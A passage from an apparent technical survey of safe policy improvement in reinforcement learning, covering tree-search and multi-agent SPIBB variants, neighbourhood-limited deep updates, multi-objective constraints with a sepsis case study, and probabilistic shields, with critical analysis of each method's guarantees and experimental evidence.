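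The theorem therefore extends SPIBB's guarantee to an infinitely long search. A finite search keeps part of the guarantee because MCTS-SPIBB copies the logging policy on the fallback set, however few simulations it runs. Its loss is still at most the error term in SPIBB's theorem minus the estimated gain. SPIBB's estimated gain cannot be negative, but an unfinished search's may be, if it picks worse well-sampled actions than the logging policy does. An analyst can check the sign of the gain before deployment by simulating both policies in the estimated model.

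Tree search needs as many records per state-action pair as SPIBB for the same guarantee, so it does not solve the shortage of records. The experiments used thresholds between 5 and 50 records per pair.

### Results with up to 35 machines

Castellini and colleagues first checked that the search matches SPIBB where both can run. On grids of up to 25 squares and on SysAdmin with seven machines, the average performance gap approached zero as the number of simulations rose from 100 to 10,000. In the safety tests, both methods always matched or beat the logging policy, while the naive method did worse on the smallest logs. Each setting had only 20 sets of logs, so the reported 15%-CVaR averages just the worst three runs and is weak evidence about rare failures.

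Further experiments added machines to SysAdmin, using a laptop with 10 gigabytes of memory, logs of 5,000 runs and a threshold of 5. SPIBB could handle at most 10 machines when it solved the value equations exactly and 12 when it solved them iteratively. Tree search improved on the logging policy with 13, 20 and 35 machines, taking about 12 seconds per decision with 4,000 simulations. At that speed, computing a policy for all 4,096 states of the 12-machine problem would take nearly 14 hours, so tree search saves time only if the system visits few of its states.

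The improvement shrank as machines were added. Castellini and colleagues report that the share of well-sampled actions fell from 98% with four machines to 4% with 35. The 4% must be an average over the states in the logs, because giving five records to 4% of all 1.2 trillion state-action pairs would take about 250 billion records. With 36 actions, 4% is an average of between one and two well-sampled actions per state, and SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two of its actions are well sampled. The gains therefore probably come from a few common states near the start of each run.

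On the boat problem, the other methods ran out of memory on grids larger than 60 by 60, while tree search still worked at 70 by 70. The difference is modest, and a better implementation of SPIBB may remove it. A log of 75,000 steps contains at most 75,000 different transitions, so a program that stores only those needs no table of |S|²|A| entries. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, by Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, presents both the tree search and SDP-SPIBB, which uses this fact.

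In their overview *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli explain that the computation SDP-SPIBB needs depends on the size of the logs, not the number of states. They say it updates the state-action pairs with nonzero estimated probabilities, and they equate these with the pairs that reach the count threshold. But a pair recorded only once also has nonzero estimates, even if it falls below the threshold. SPIBB's proof needs the pairs below the threshold in the model, so an implementation that skipped them would lose the guarantee.

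### Several agents

Tree search fails when there are too many actions. If 32 agents each choose between two actions, there are 4.3 billion joint actions, too many for the search to try each one even once. The logs are also unlikely to contain the same joint action in the same state more than a few times.

*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both difficulties by assuming that each agent interacts directly with only a few others. The method counts records separately for each part of the system and applies the fallback rule of factored SPIBB, but for each part it includes only the actions of the agents that affect that part.

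They also split the value of a joint action into a term for each agent and a term for each pair of neighbouring agents:

Q(a) = Σ Q_i(a_i) + Σ Q_ij(a_i, a_j)

For 32 agents in a ring, this takes 64 + 128 = 192 numbers instead of 4.3 billion.

At each step of a simulation, the algorithm draws a joint action from the logging policy. If that action is in the fallback set, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise, it takes the highest-value joint action made up of well-sampled local actions. As in SPIBB, every fallback action keeps its logging probability and the best well-sampled action gets the rest. The algorithm does this without listing the joint actions.

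It offers two ways to find the best joint action. In Max-Plus, neighbouring agents repeatedly exchange estimates of how much each of their actions could contribute, and then each agent picks its best action. Max-Plus is guaranteed to find the optimum only if the interaction graph has no cycles. Variable elimination is exact for any graph but can take exponential time.

The convergence theorem needs stronger conditions than the single-agent one, since both the value and the exploration bonus must split as assumed. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that splitting the bonus is valid, and they cite their experiments as support. The weakness of pooled counts also affects the safety claim. The ring used in the main experiments is a cycle, so Max-Plus has no guarantee there.

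Those experiments used a version of SysAdmin in which an agent controls each machine, with up to 10³⁰ joint states. With eight agents, the logging policy scored about 12, MCTS-SPIBB 13 and the new method 22. In the later overview, with 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000, MCTS-SPIBB and SDP-SPIBB both reached about 15. SDP-SPIBB does not rely on sampling, so the new method's remaining lead probably comes from its larger local counts rather than better search.

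With 24 and 32 agents, only the Max-Plus version improved on the logging policy. Variable elimination was already too slow with 16 agents, which is surprising if the interaction graph is the ring itself, because a good elimination order then never involves more than three agents at once. The slowness may come from the order used or from the implementation.

In the other test, up to 16 drones delivered goods, each with ten possible actions. The average score rose from 457.7 to 655.6 with eight drones and from 454.2 to 748.1 with 16.

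The evidence for safety is weaker. With logs of five runs on the eight-machine ring, the method scored 13.1, and the same search without SPIBB's restriction scored 10.9. With 50 logged runs in the drone problem, the scores were 412.1 and 372.1. Bianchi and colleagues call 412.1 similar to the logging policy's score, but the logging policy scored 457.7 in their other experiment with eight drones. Their CVaR averages the worst 15% of runs of a deployed policy, so it measures bad luck after deployment, not the effect of misleading logs.

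### Uncertainty estimates without counts

A neural network that represents a policy or its values can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, but it does not provide a count of the records that support each prediction. SPIBB-DQN used pseudo-counts as an early substitute. Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli name guarantees for policies that rely on neural networks as an open challenge.

Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed deep-SPIBB, which replaces SPIBB's counts with uncertainty estimates from deep learning. They acknowledge that these estimates do not support the guarantees available for small, finite systems. They argue that using uncertainty to limit departures from the logging policy, as SPIBB does, is more robust than using it to subtract a penalty from the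 estimated values. In their experiments, deep-SPIBB outperformed penalty methods that used the same uncertainty estimates.

This fits the results on small problems, where restricting the policy led to better performance in the worst runs than using penalties when data were scarce. But neither approach protects against bad actions if the estimated uncertainty is too low.

### Updates within a neighbourhood

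*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) introduced a new method and replaced the fixed set of logs with online learning. The agent runs each new policy and collects fresh data before the next update. The method always compares a new policy with the agent's current one.

The agent learns an encoder, a network that compresses each observation into a simpler internal state, and a world model that predicts rewards and transitions between these states. Delgrange and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead the agent. The first is a version of the naive method's problem. If the current policy almost never enters some region, errors there hardly affect the model's average loss. In their example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative, so the best policy in the model goes directly to that region.

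The other problem arises when the encoder gives two different situations the same internal state. Suppose the agent meets the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, and an action earns 2 in the first and −20 in the second. Always taking this action earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average. If the current policy takes the action 1% of the time, it incurs the penalty in only one run in a thousand, so its data contain almost no signal for training the encoder to separate the two situations.

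To limit both problems, Delgrange and colleagues restrict each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy. For every action in every state, the ratio of the new probability to the old one must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action's probability can fall by at most half or rise by at most half. In the four-action state, the best update within these limits is:

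| Action | Estimated value | Current policy | Best update, C = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Average estimated value | | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The limit does not use counts, but it still guards against relying on rarely tried actions, because a rare action stays rare after one update. It also limits the effect of the model's error. Suppose the model's prediction is off by 20 for an action that the current policy takes 1% of the time, which adds 0.2 to the average error in that state. With C = 1.2, the new policy takes the action at most 1.2% of the time, so the action adds at most 0.24. Without a limit, the new policy could always take the action, and its contribution could rise to 20.

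Their first theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions and assumes that the agent knows the exact value of each action under its current policy. If every update picks the best policy in the current policy's neighbourhood, performance never falls and converges to the optimum. That neighbourhood includes the current policy itself, so the best update is at least as good in every state. The performance-difference formula, which also underlies Soft-SPIBB's one-step theorem, then shows that overall performance cannot fall.

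The neighbourhood limits each update, but not how far the policy can move over many updates. With C = 1.2, an action's probability can rise from 1% to 50% in 22 updates, and the agent collects new records of that action after each one. An analyst with a fixed set of logs cannot collect new records, so repeated offline updates lack this safeguard.

The later theorems do without exact values and bound the gap between a policy's performance in the world model and in the real system. The bounds depend on the model's losses for predicting rewards and transitions, which the agent measures on its own recent data. If these losses are small and the update stays in the neighbourhood, an improvement in the model carries over to the real system, up to an error. Another theorem shows that the same losses keep the encoder from merging states with different values. The losses play the same role as the error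 function in SPIBB, but the agent can reduce them by training the network, whereas SPIBB's error function depends on counts that are fixed by the logs.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the algorithm on 57 Atari games, a standard benchmark for learning from screen images. They report that it matches or exceeds strong existing methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used online algorithm that limits the same ratio of probabilities less strictly. This is evidence that the restriction does not reduce performance, but game scores alone do not measure how often an update made the policy worse.

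### One improvement step or several

Offline methods with neural networks usually use a penalty to keep the policy close to the logged actions. TD3+BC, a common example, trains a policy network (the actor) to choose actions with high estimated values and penalizes the squared distance between its actions and the logged ones. A parameter T sets the weight of the estimated values relative to the distance, so a higher T allows larger departures from the logs.

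*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* compares one such step with a chain of smaller steps that splits T equally among K actors. The first actor stays close to the logged actions, each later actor stays close to the one before it, and the user deploys only the last. The experiments used nine simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with four training runs per setting. The table gives the average score for three ranges of T.

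| Range of T | One step (TD3+BC) | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

At low T, the number of steps makes little difference. In the middle range, the single step does much worse and the four-step chain reaches its best results. This range starts just above the value where the single step peaks, so the comparison there favours the chain. In the highest range, every method does badly.

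Most of the gain in these results seems to come from staying close to the data rather than from moving further away in small steps. The first actor in a four-step chain has a quarter of the total T, and it alone supplies the actions that the value network trains on, so it is the same as TD3+BC with T/4. In the middle range, the last actor scores 9.1 points more than the first, so the first averages about 71. That is 29 points above TD3+BC with the full T, out of a total gain of 38.

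The remaining nine points come from the later actors, which move further from the logged actions. This gain does not depend on anchoring each actor to the previous one, because anchoring all later actors to the first instead gave an average score 0.7 points higher. For T between 12 and 20, the last actor did no better than the first.

The extra steps can also do harm when the logging policy is already good. In experiments that trained the actor a different way, using logs from expert policies for two of the tasks, a single step kept a high score at T = 1.5, while longer chains collapsed. A policy trained on expert logs has little room to improve but can get much worse, as was the case with good logging policies in the SPIBB experiments.

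The study includes a bound on improvement, but it is not a high-probability guarantee. If the estimated objective is within ε of the true one for every policy in the chain, the true objective can fall by at most 2ε plus the training errors, less a term that grows with the distance moved. The bound for the naive method in the planning section has the same form, but the counts limited ε there, and here the logs provide no way to determine its size. The bound also assumes that the value estimates stay fixed, but they change during training in the experiments.

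The chain's practical advantage is that it works over a wider range of settings. For T above 1.5, the average score fell below 20 in 54% of task and T combinations with one step and in 25% with four. For an analyst who has only logs, SPIBB's threshold had the same advantage over RaMDP's penalty.

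## Adding explicit safety requirements (2021 to 2026)

All the guarantees so far are about expected return, so they protect only what the reward measures. Suppose a plant can run a machine slowly or fast. A slow shift produces 1 unit and has a 1% chance of an accident. A fast shift produces 1.2 units and has a 5% chance. The operators choose each speed half the time, so they average 1.1 units per shift and have accidents in 3% of shifts. If the reward counts only output and the logs contain enough shifts at both speeds, SPIBB always runs the machine fast. Output rises to 1.2 units, which meets the guarantee, but the accident rate rises to 5%.

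With too few records, SPIBB copies the operators. The accident rate then stays at 3%, even if the law permits only 2%.

Penalizing accidents in the reward helps only if the penalty is set correctly. At 4 units per accident, the fast speed scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and the operators score 1.1 − 0.12 = 0.98, so switching to the fast speed still counts as an improvement despite the extra accidents.

### A constraint for each objective

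Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, give each objective its own reward and its own guarantee. A cost such as accidents becomes a negative reward. The user sets a weight λ_k for each objective k, and the problem is to

maximise Σ_k λ_k · ρ_k(π, M) subject to Pr( ρ_k(π, M) ≥ ρ_k(π_b, M) − ζ for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ρ_k is the performance measured with reward k. The weights determine what the new policy should improve. The constraints cover every objective, including those with a weight of 0, so a badly chosen weight cannot justify a large loss on any of them. This is an instance of the Seldonian framework, in which the user defines the unacceptable outcomes.

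The algorithm extends Soft-SPIBB. In each state it solves a linear program that maximises the weighted value within Soft-SPIBB's budget for deviating from the logging policy. It adds one condition per objective:

Σ_a π(a|s) · [ Q_k(s,a) − V_k(s) ] ≥ 0

Here Q_k(s,a) is the estimated value, for objective k, of taking action a in state s and then following the logging policy. V_k(s) is the estimated value of following the logging policy from state s. By these estimates, the new policy must therefore be at least as good as the logging policy in every state and on every objective.

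In the plant, if the new policy runs fast with probability p, the condition on output requires p to be at least 0.5 and the condition on accidents requires it to be at most 0.5, so only the operators' own policy meets both. Adding a third speed can make improvement possible. Suppose a medium shift produces 1.15 units with a 2% accident rate, and the operators use each speed a third of the time, averaging 1.117 units and 2.67% accidents. With plenty of data and all the weight on output, the algorithm chooses medium 78% of the time and fast 22%. Output rises to 1.161, but the accident rate stays at 2.67% because reducing it has no weight in the objective.

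Satija and colleagues take their guarantee from Soft-SPIBB's one-step theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from any starting state is at most εV_max/(1 − γ) on every objective, where ε is the budget. Additional objectives require little extra data because their number appears only inside a logarithm. In the running example, going from one objective to two raises the error function e_Q by about 4%.

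The added conditions also fix the flaw that appears in Soft-SPIBB after several improvement steps, because they use the logging policy's own values to evaluate the new policy. The theorem's other gap remains, because those values still come from the estimated model.

The guarantee is also relative to the logging policy. If an accident ends the run and counts as a loss of 1, an allowed loss of 0.1 permits roughly ten more accidents per hundred runs than under the logging policy, ignoring discounting. Satija and colleagues note that the method could instead enforce a fixed limit and return "no solution found" when the bound cannot confirm that the limit is met. The bound would first have to be tight enough to be useful.

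### Tests on grids with pits

The first experiments used 100 random ten-by-ten grids in which each cell had a 30% chance of being a pit. The main reward was 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. A second reward was −1 for every action taken in a pit. The logging policies mixed the best policy with a random one, and the logs contained 10 to 2,000 runs. A method failed if its policy did worse than the logging policy on either reward.

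Maximising the weighted sum in the estimated model often failed at every log size. Adding the conditions on each objective without Soft-SPIBB's budget still led to many failures on small logs. The full method kept its failure rate below the allowed 10% at every log size, although the rate rose with the budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, even the smallest budget in these comparisons, 0.01, gives an admissible loss of V_max, so the low failure rates are an experimental result and do not test the theorem.

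Satija and colleagues also built a multi-objective version of the held-out test. It tests ten mixtures of a candidate and the logging policy on the same held-out data, checking each of d objectives with a failure probability of δ/d, and returns the best mixture that passes every test. Because it divides δ among the objectives but not among the mixtures, the chance of returning a bad policy could exceed δ. With tuned settings, the method improved less than multi-objective SPIBB on the same data.

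With more than 17 objectives, both methods mostly returned the logging policy.

### Treating sepsis

The medical test used the records of 20,954 sepsis patients, 2,888 of whom died, from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and the main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Satija and colleagues grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses of the two treatments into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours.

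The main reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second reward was −10 whenever a policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times for that state in the training data. The researchers could not test the policies on patients, so they scored them on held-out records with an estimator that combines importance weights with a model's predictions.

| Policy | Weight on survival, rare treatments | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
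|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | 1, 0 | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 1, 0 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum only | 1, 1 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 1, 1 | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The high survival scores are not credible. With 86% of patients surviving, the clinicians would score 72.4 without discounting, so discounting lowers their score by about 11%. At that rate, a policy that saved every patient would score about 89. A score of 97.7 is impossible unless patients also leave intensive care much sooner, and 86.8 would mean that deaths fall from 14% to about 1.5%. Policies probably score too well by choosing actions whose effects cannot be determined from the records, such as treatments that doctors gave only to patients who looked likely to recover. Satija and colleagues warn that their scores are only a proxy and that the policies are not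 ready for use.

The comparison of prescriptions is more informative. In 722 of the 750 states, the clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressors. The policy that maximised survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states, including 295 with large doses. Multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93, including 47 with large doses. Much of this caution comes from the second reward, not the safety conditions. With equal weights, removing Soft-SPIBB's budget left the scores unchanged to two decimal places, so the budget seems to have had no effect. These runs also used δ = 1, which leaves no guarantee.

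Deleting rare treatments from the records did not work as well as penalizing them. When the researchers removed every state-action pair with fewer than 100 records, the standard method's survival score fell to 11.3. Their method, which penalized the same pairs, scored 86.8, though the doubts about the estimator apply to this figure too.

### Requirements in order of importance

A designer with many requirements also has to turn them into rewards and costs. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) derives these from a ranked list of the requirements. In its example, a cart has to bring an upright pole to a target, but an obstacle hangs over the track and the pole must tip to pass beneath it. Safety comes first, so the pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on the track. Reaching the target comes second, and keeping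 the pole nearly upright for comfort comes last.

Each safety requirement has its own cost, separate from the reward. The cost is 1 when the system violates the requirement, and a violation ends the run. The reward is 1 for each step that ends in the target area. Because this reward is rare, the method adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to guide the learner, where Ψ measures how close a state comes to meeting the target and comfort requirements. The comfort score counts only in proportion to the target score, so a target score of 0.5 and a comfort score of 0.8 give Ψ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Additions of this form do not change which policy is best. Since the basic reward ignores comfort, the comfort requirements can influence learning but not which policy is best.

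The method then improves the policy in rounds, each time collecting new data with the current policy. It uses held-out runs and importance sampling to compute an upper bound on each of the candidate's k costs, with a t-test at level δ/k. It deploys the candidate only if no bound exceeds its limit, which may be a fixed threshold or the current policy's estimated cost. Berducci and Grosu prove that if the average weighted costs are normally distributed, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no cost rises.

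The proof covers a single test, but the algorithm may revise the candidate and test it again on the same held-out runs until one version passes. Also, with small samples the t-test's bounds tend to be too low, which is safe for a lower bound on returns but not for an upper bound on costs. For example, if an accident happens in 1% of runs, 200 logged runs contain none 13% of the time. Every weighted cost is then 0, so the estimated spread and the upper bound are also 0, and any candidate passes.

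Berducci and Grosu tested the reward and the safe updates separately. They tested the updates on balancing a pole near a target, with five runs per setting. Ordinary policy gradient learning was faster than the safe version when its learning rate suited the problem, but its costs fluctuated widely at a rate ten times higher. The safe version improved steadily at both rates.

### A shield computed from logs

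Limits relative to the logging policy do not help when the logging policy is too dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues instead use a shield, a technique from formal verification that specifies which actions an agent may take in each state. Shields normally require a known model of every part of the system that matters for safety. Here the analyst supplies the unsafe states, the target states and a transition graph showing the states each action can lead to, and the transition probabilities are estimated from the logs.

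The first step puts an interval around each transition probability:

P̂(s′|s,a) ± √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s,a)) )

δ_T is the failure probability δ_I of the whole shield divided by the number of transitions in the graph. All the true probabilities then lie inside their intervals with probability at least 1 − δ_I. A transition that the graph excludes has a probability of exactly 0, and one that it includes has a lower limit just above 0.

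The 100 state-action pairs in the running example have at most four next states each, so there are at most 400 transitions. With δ_I = 0.1, δ_T is 0.00025 and the logarithm is 9.0. Suppose the square to the right of the agent is a hole, and 10 of 100 logged moves up slipped into it. The margin is √(9.0/200), or 0.21, so the probability of falling lies between almost 0 and 0.31.

The second step computes the probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one, under the safest policy and the least favourable transition probabilities. Target states have value 1 and unsafe states have value 0. In any other state, the value of an action is the lowest expected value of the next state that the intervals allow, and the value of the state is that of its best action. Existing model checkers compute this probability efficiently.

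The third step forbids every action whose worst-case probability of staying safe is at most 1 − θ. If the other squares around the agent are completely safe, this probability is 0.69 for moving up. With θ = 0.2, the shield forbids the move, although its true risk of 10% is within the 20% limit. If a tenth of the moves keep slipping, the shield will allow the move after about 450 records.

This is far below the millions of records SPIBB's theorem needs, because the known graph removes the factor 2^|S| and an error in a probability is not multiplied by V_max/(1 − γ). Risks still add up along a route. A route with ten moves beside holes needs a worst-case risk of about 2% on each of those moves. That takes roughly 10,000 records of each move, even if the agent almost never slipped.

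In practice, Galesloot and colleagues centre each interval on a smoothed estimate, as if the logs contained a few extra records of every possible next state. With the smoothing setting they use for two of their benchmarks, the 10% in the example becomes 14/116, or 12%. Their proof does not strictly cover the shifted interval, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequency, but the shift quickly becomes negligible as records accumulate.

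### What an allowed action guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ_I, every action the shield allows can lead to a target safely with probability at least 1 − θ in the true model. The proof assumes that every state has at least one such action. If a state has none, the algorithm allows the action closest to the threshold and any others within a margin κ of it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

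The guarantee also assumes that the agent follows the safest policy after the action, but the new policy may take one allowed risk after another. Suppose an agent can walk to the target without danger, or first collect a reward with a 15% risk of falling into a hole. If it avoids the hole, it returns to where it started and can choose again. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action every time. The probability of avoiding the hole in ten attempts is 0.85¹⁰, about 20%. Galesloot and colleagues deliberately ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable. They call a policy safe if it uses only allowed actions, which does not limit the total risk of a run to θ.

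### Running SPIBB inside the shield

The shield changes SPIBB in two places and leaves the rest of the update the same. It first removes forbidden actions from the logging policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. It then adds all forbidden state-action pairs to the fallback set, so the new policy copies their probability of 0 from the modified logging policy.

In the four-action state from the earlier sections, the estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logging probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and actions 1 and 4 have too few records. If the shield forbids action 3, the shielded logging policy has probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0.3. This lowers the logging policy's average estimated value from 2.6 to 2.4. SPIBB cannot improve on the shielded policy because action 2 is the only allowed action with enough records.

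The performance guarantee therefore compares the new policy with the shielded logging policy, not the original one. Shielding can lower performance by any amount if the highest-reward actions are also the most dangerous.

Even this weaker comparison lacks a complete proof, because SPIBB's theorem requires the logs to come from the policy it falls back on. Here it falls back on the shielded policy, but the logs come from the original one. The shielded policy also takes some rarely logged actions more often. In the example, the probability of action 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which gives the unreliable estimate for that action more weight. The shield's guarantee still holds whichever policy produced the logs, because it depends only on single transitions.

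### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI, which penalises uncertain values, with shielded versions of both. They used 1,000 sets of logs of each size, estimated the logging policy from the logs, and set δ_I to 0.1.

| Benchmark | States | Unsafe outcome | SPIBB threshold | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 50 | one of five traps | 3 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | boat goes over the waterfall | 7 | 0.2 |
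| Frozen Lake | 64 | hole in the ice | 3 | 0.2 |
| Pac-Man | 117,649 | collision with a ghost | 3 | 0.01 |

The shielded methods did better on small logs, both on average and in the 1%-CVaR, but the difference mostly disappeared as the logs grew. The gain was largest in Pac-Man, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every log size. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies scored just above 0 because they avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. On the random problems, even the shielded policies started slightly below 0, because many actions risk eventually leading to a trap.

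The improvement on small logs probably comes more from the analyst's knowledge than from the intervals. On Frozen Lake, the margin for a pair with three records is about 1.3, so its intervals run from almost 0 to 1 and give no information about the probabilities. That leaves the shield with only the graph and the list of holes, which the unshielded methods lacked. The comparison shows that this information is useful, but not how much the statistical part of the shield adds.

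The evidence on safety is also indirect, because Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from returns, using the fact that unsafe states have negative rewards in all four benchmarks. A negative average return shows that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average can still have frequent accidents if it reaches the goal often enough.

With θ fixed, the shielded logging policy performed worse on some benchmarks as the logs grew, because the intervals narrowed and the shield allowed more actions. θ had been chosen to work well on small logs. At any setting of θ, the shield may also block an action with a high reward and a small risk.

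### Updating the shield with new data

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield while an agent learns online. The shield allows actions that can keep the risk over a fixed number of future steps to at most 5%. Until the first update, which comes after 1,000 runs, almost no action is safe enough for a shield based on cautious intervals, so it mostly uses its rule for states with no safe enough action.

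In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the final policies were still unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold, and the shield mostly used that rule. Brorholt and colleagues trace part of the problem to the agent's first route. The agent soon collects many records there, which narrow the intervals, so the shield keeps it on that route even if a less explored one is safer. By default they use intervals without a statistical guarantee. Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality have a guarantee, but sometimes never became precise enough.

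How far ahead the shield looks also matters. In one test, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, it let the agent take the risky road, and 40% of runs ended badly. When it looked 100 steps ahead, it prevented this entirely. The offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues has no such limit.

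A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from ever learning that a forbidden action is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and choose at random in 5% of its steps, accepting some accidents during training. An organisation that repeatedly deploys a shielded policy and learns from its logs faces the same trade-off, because the new logs contain no records of the actions the shield has blocked.
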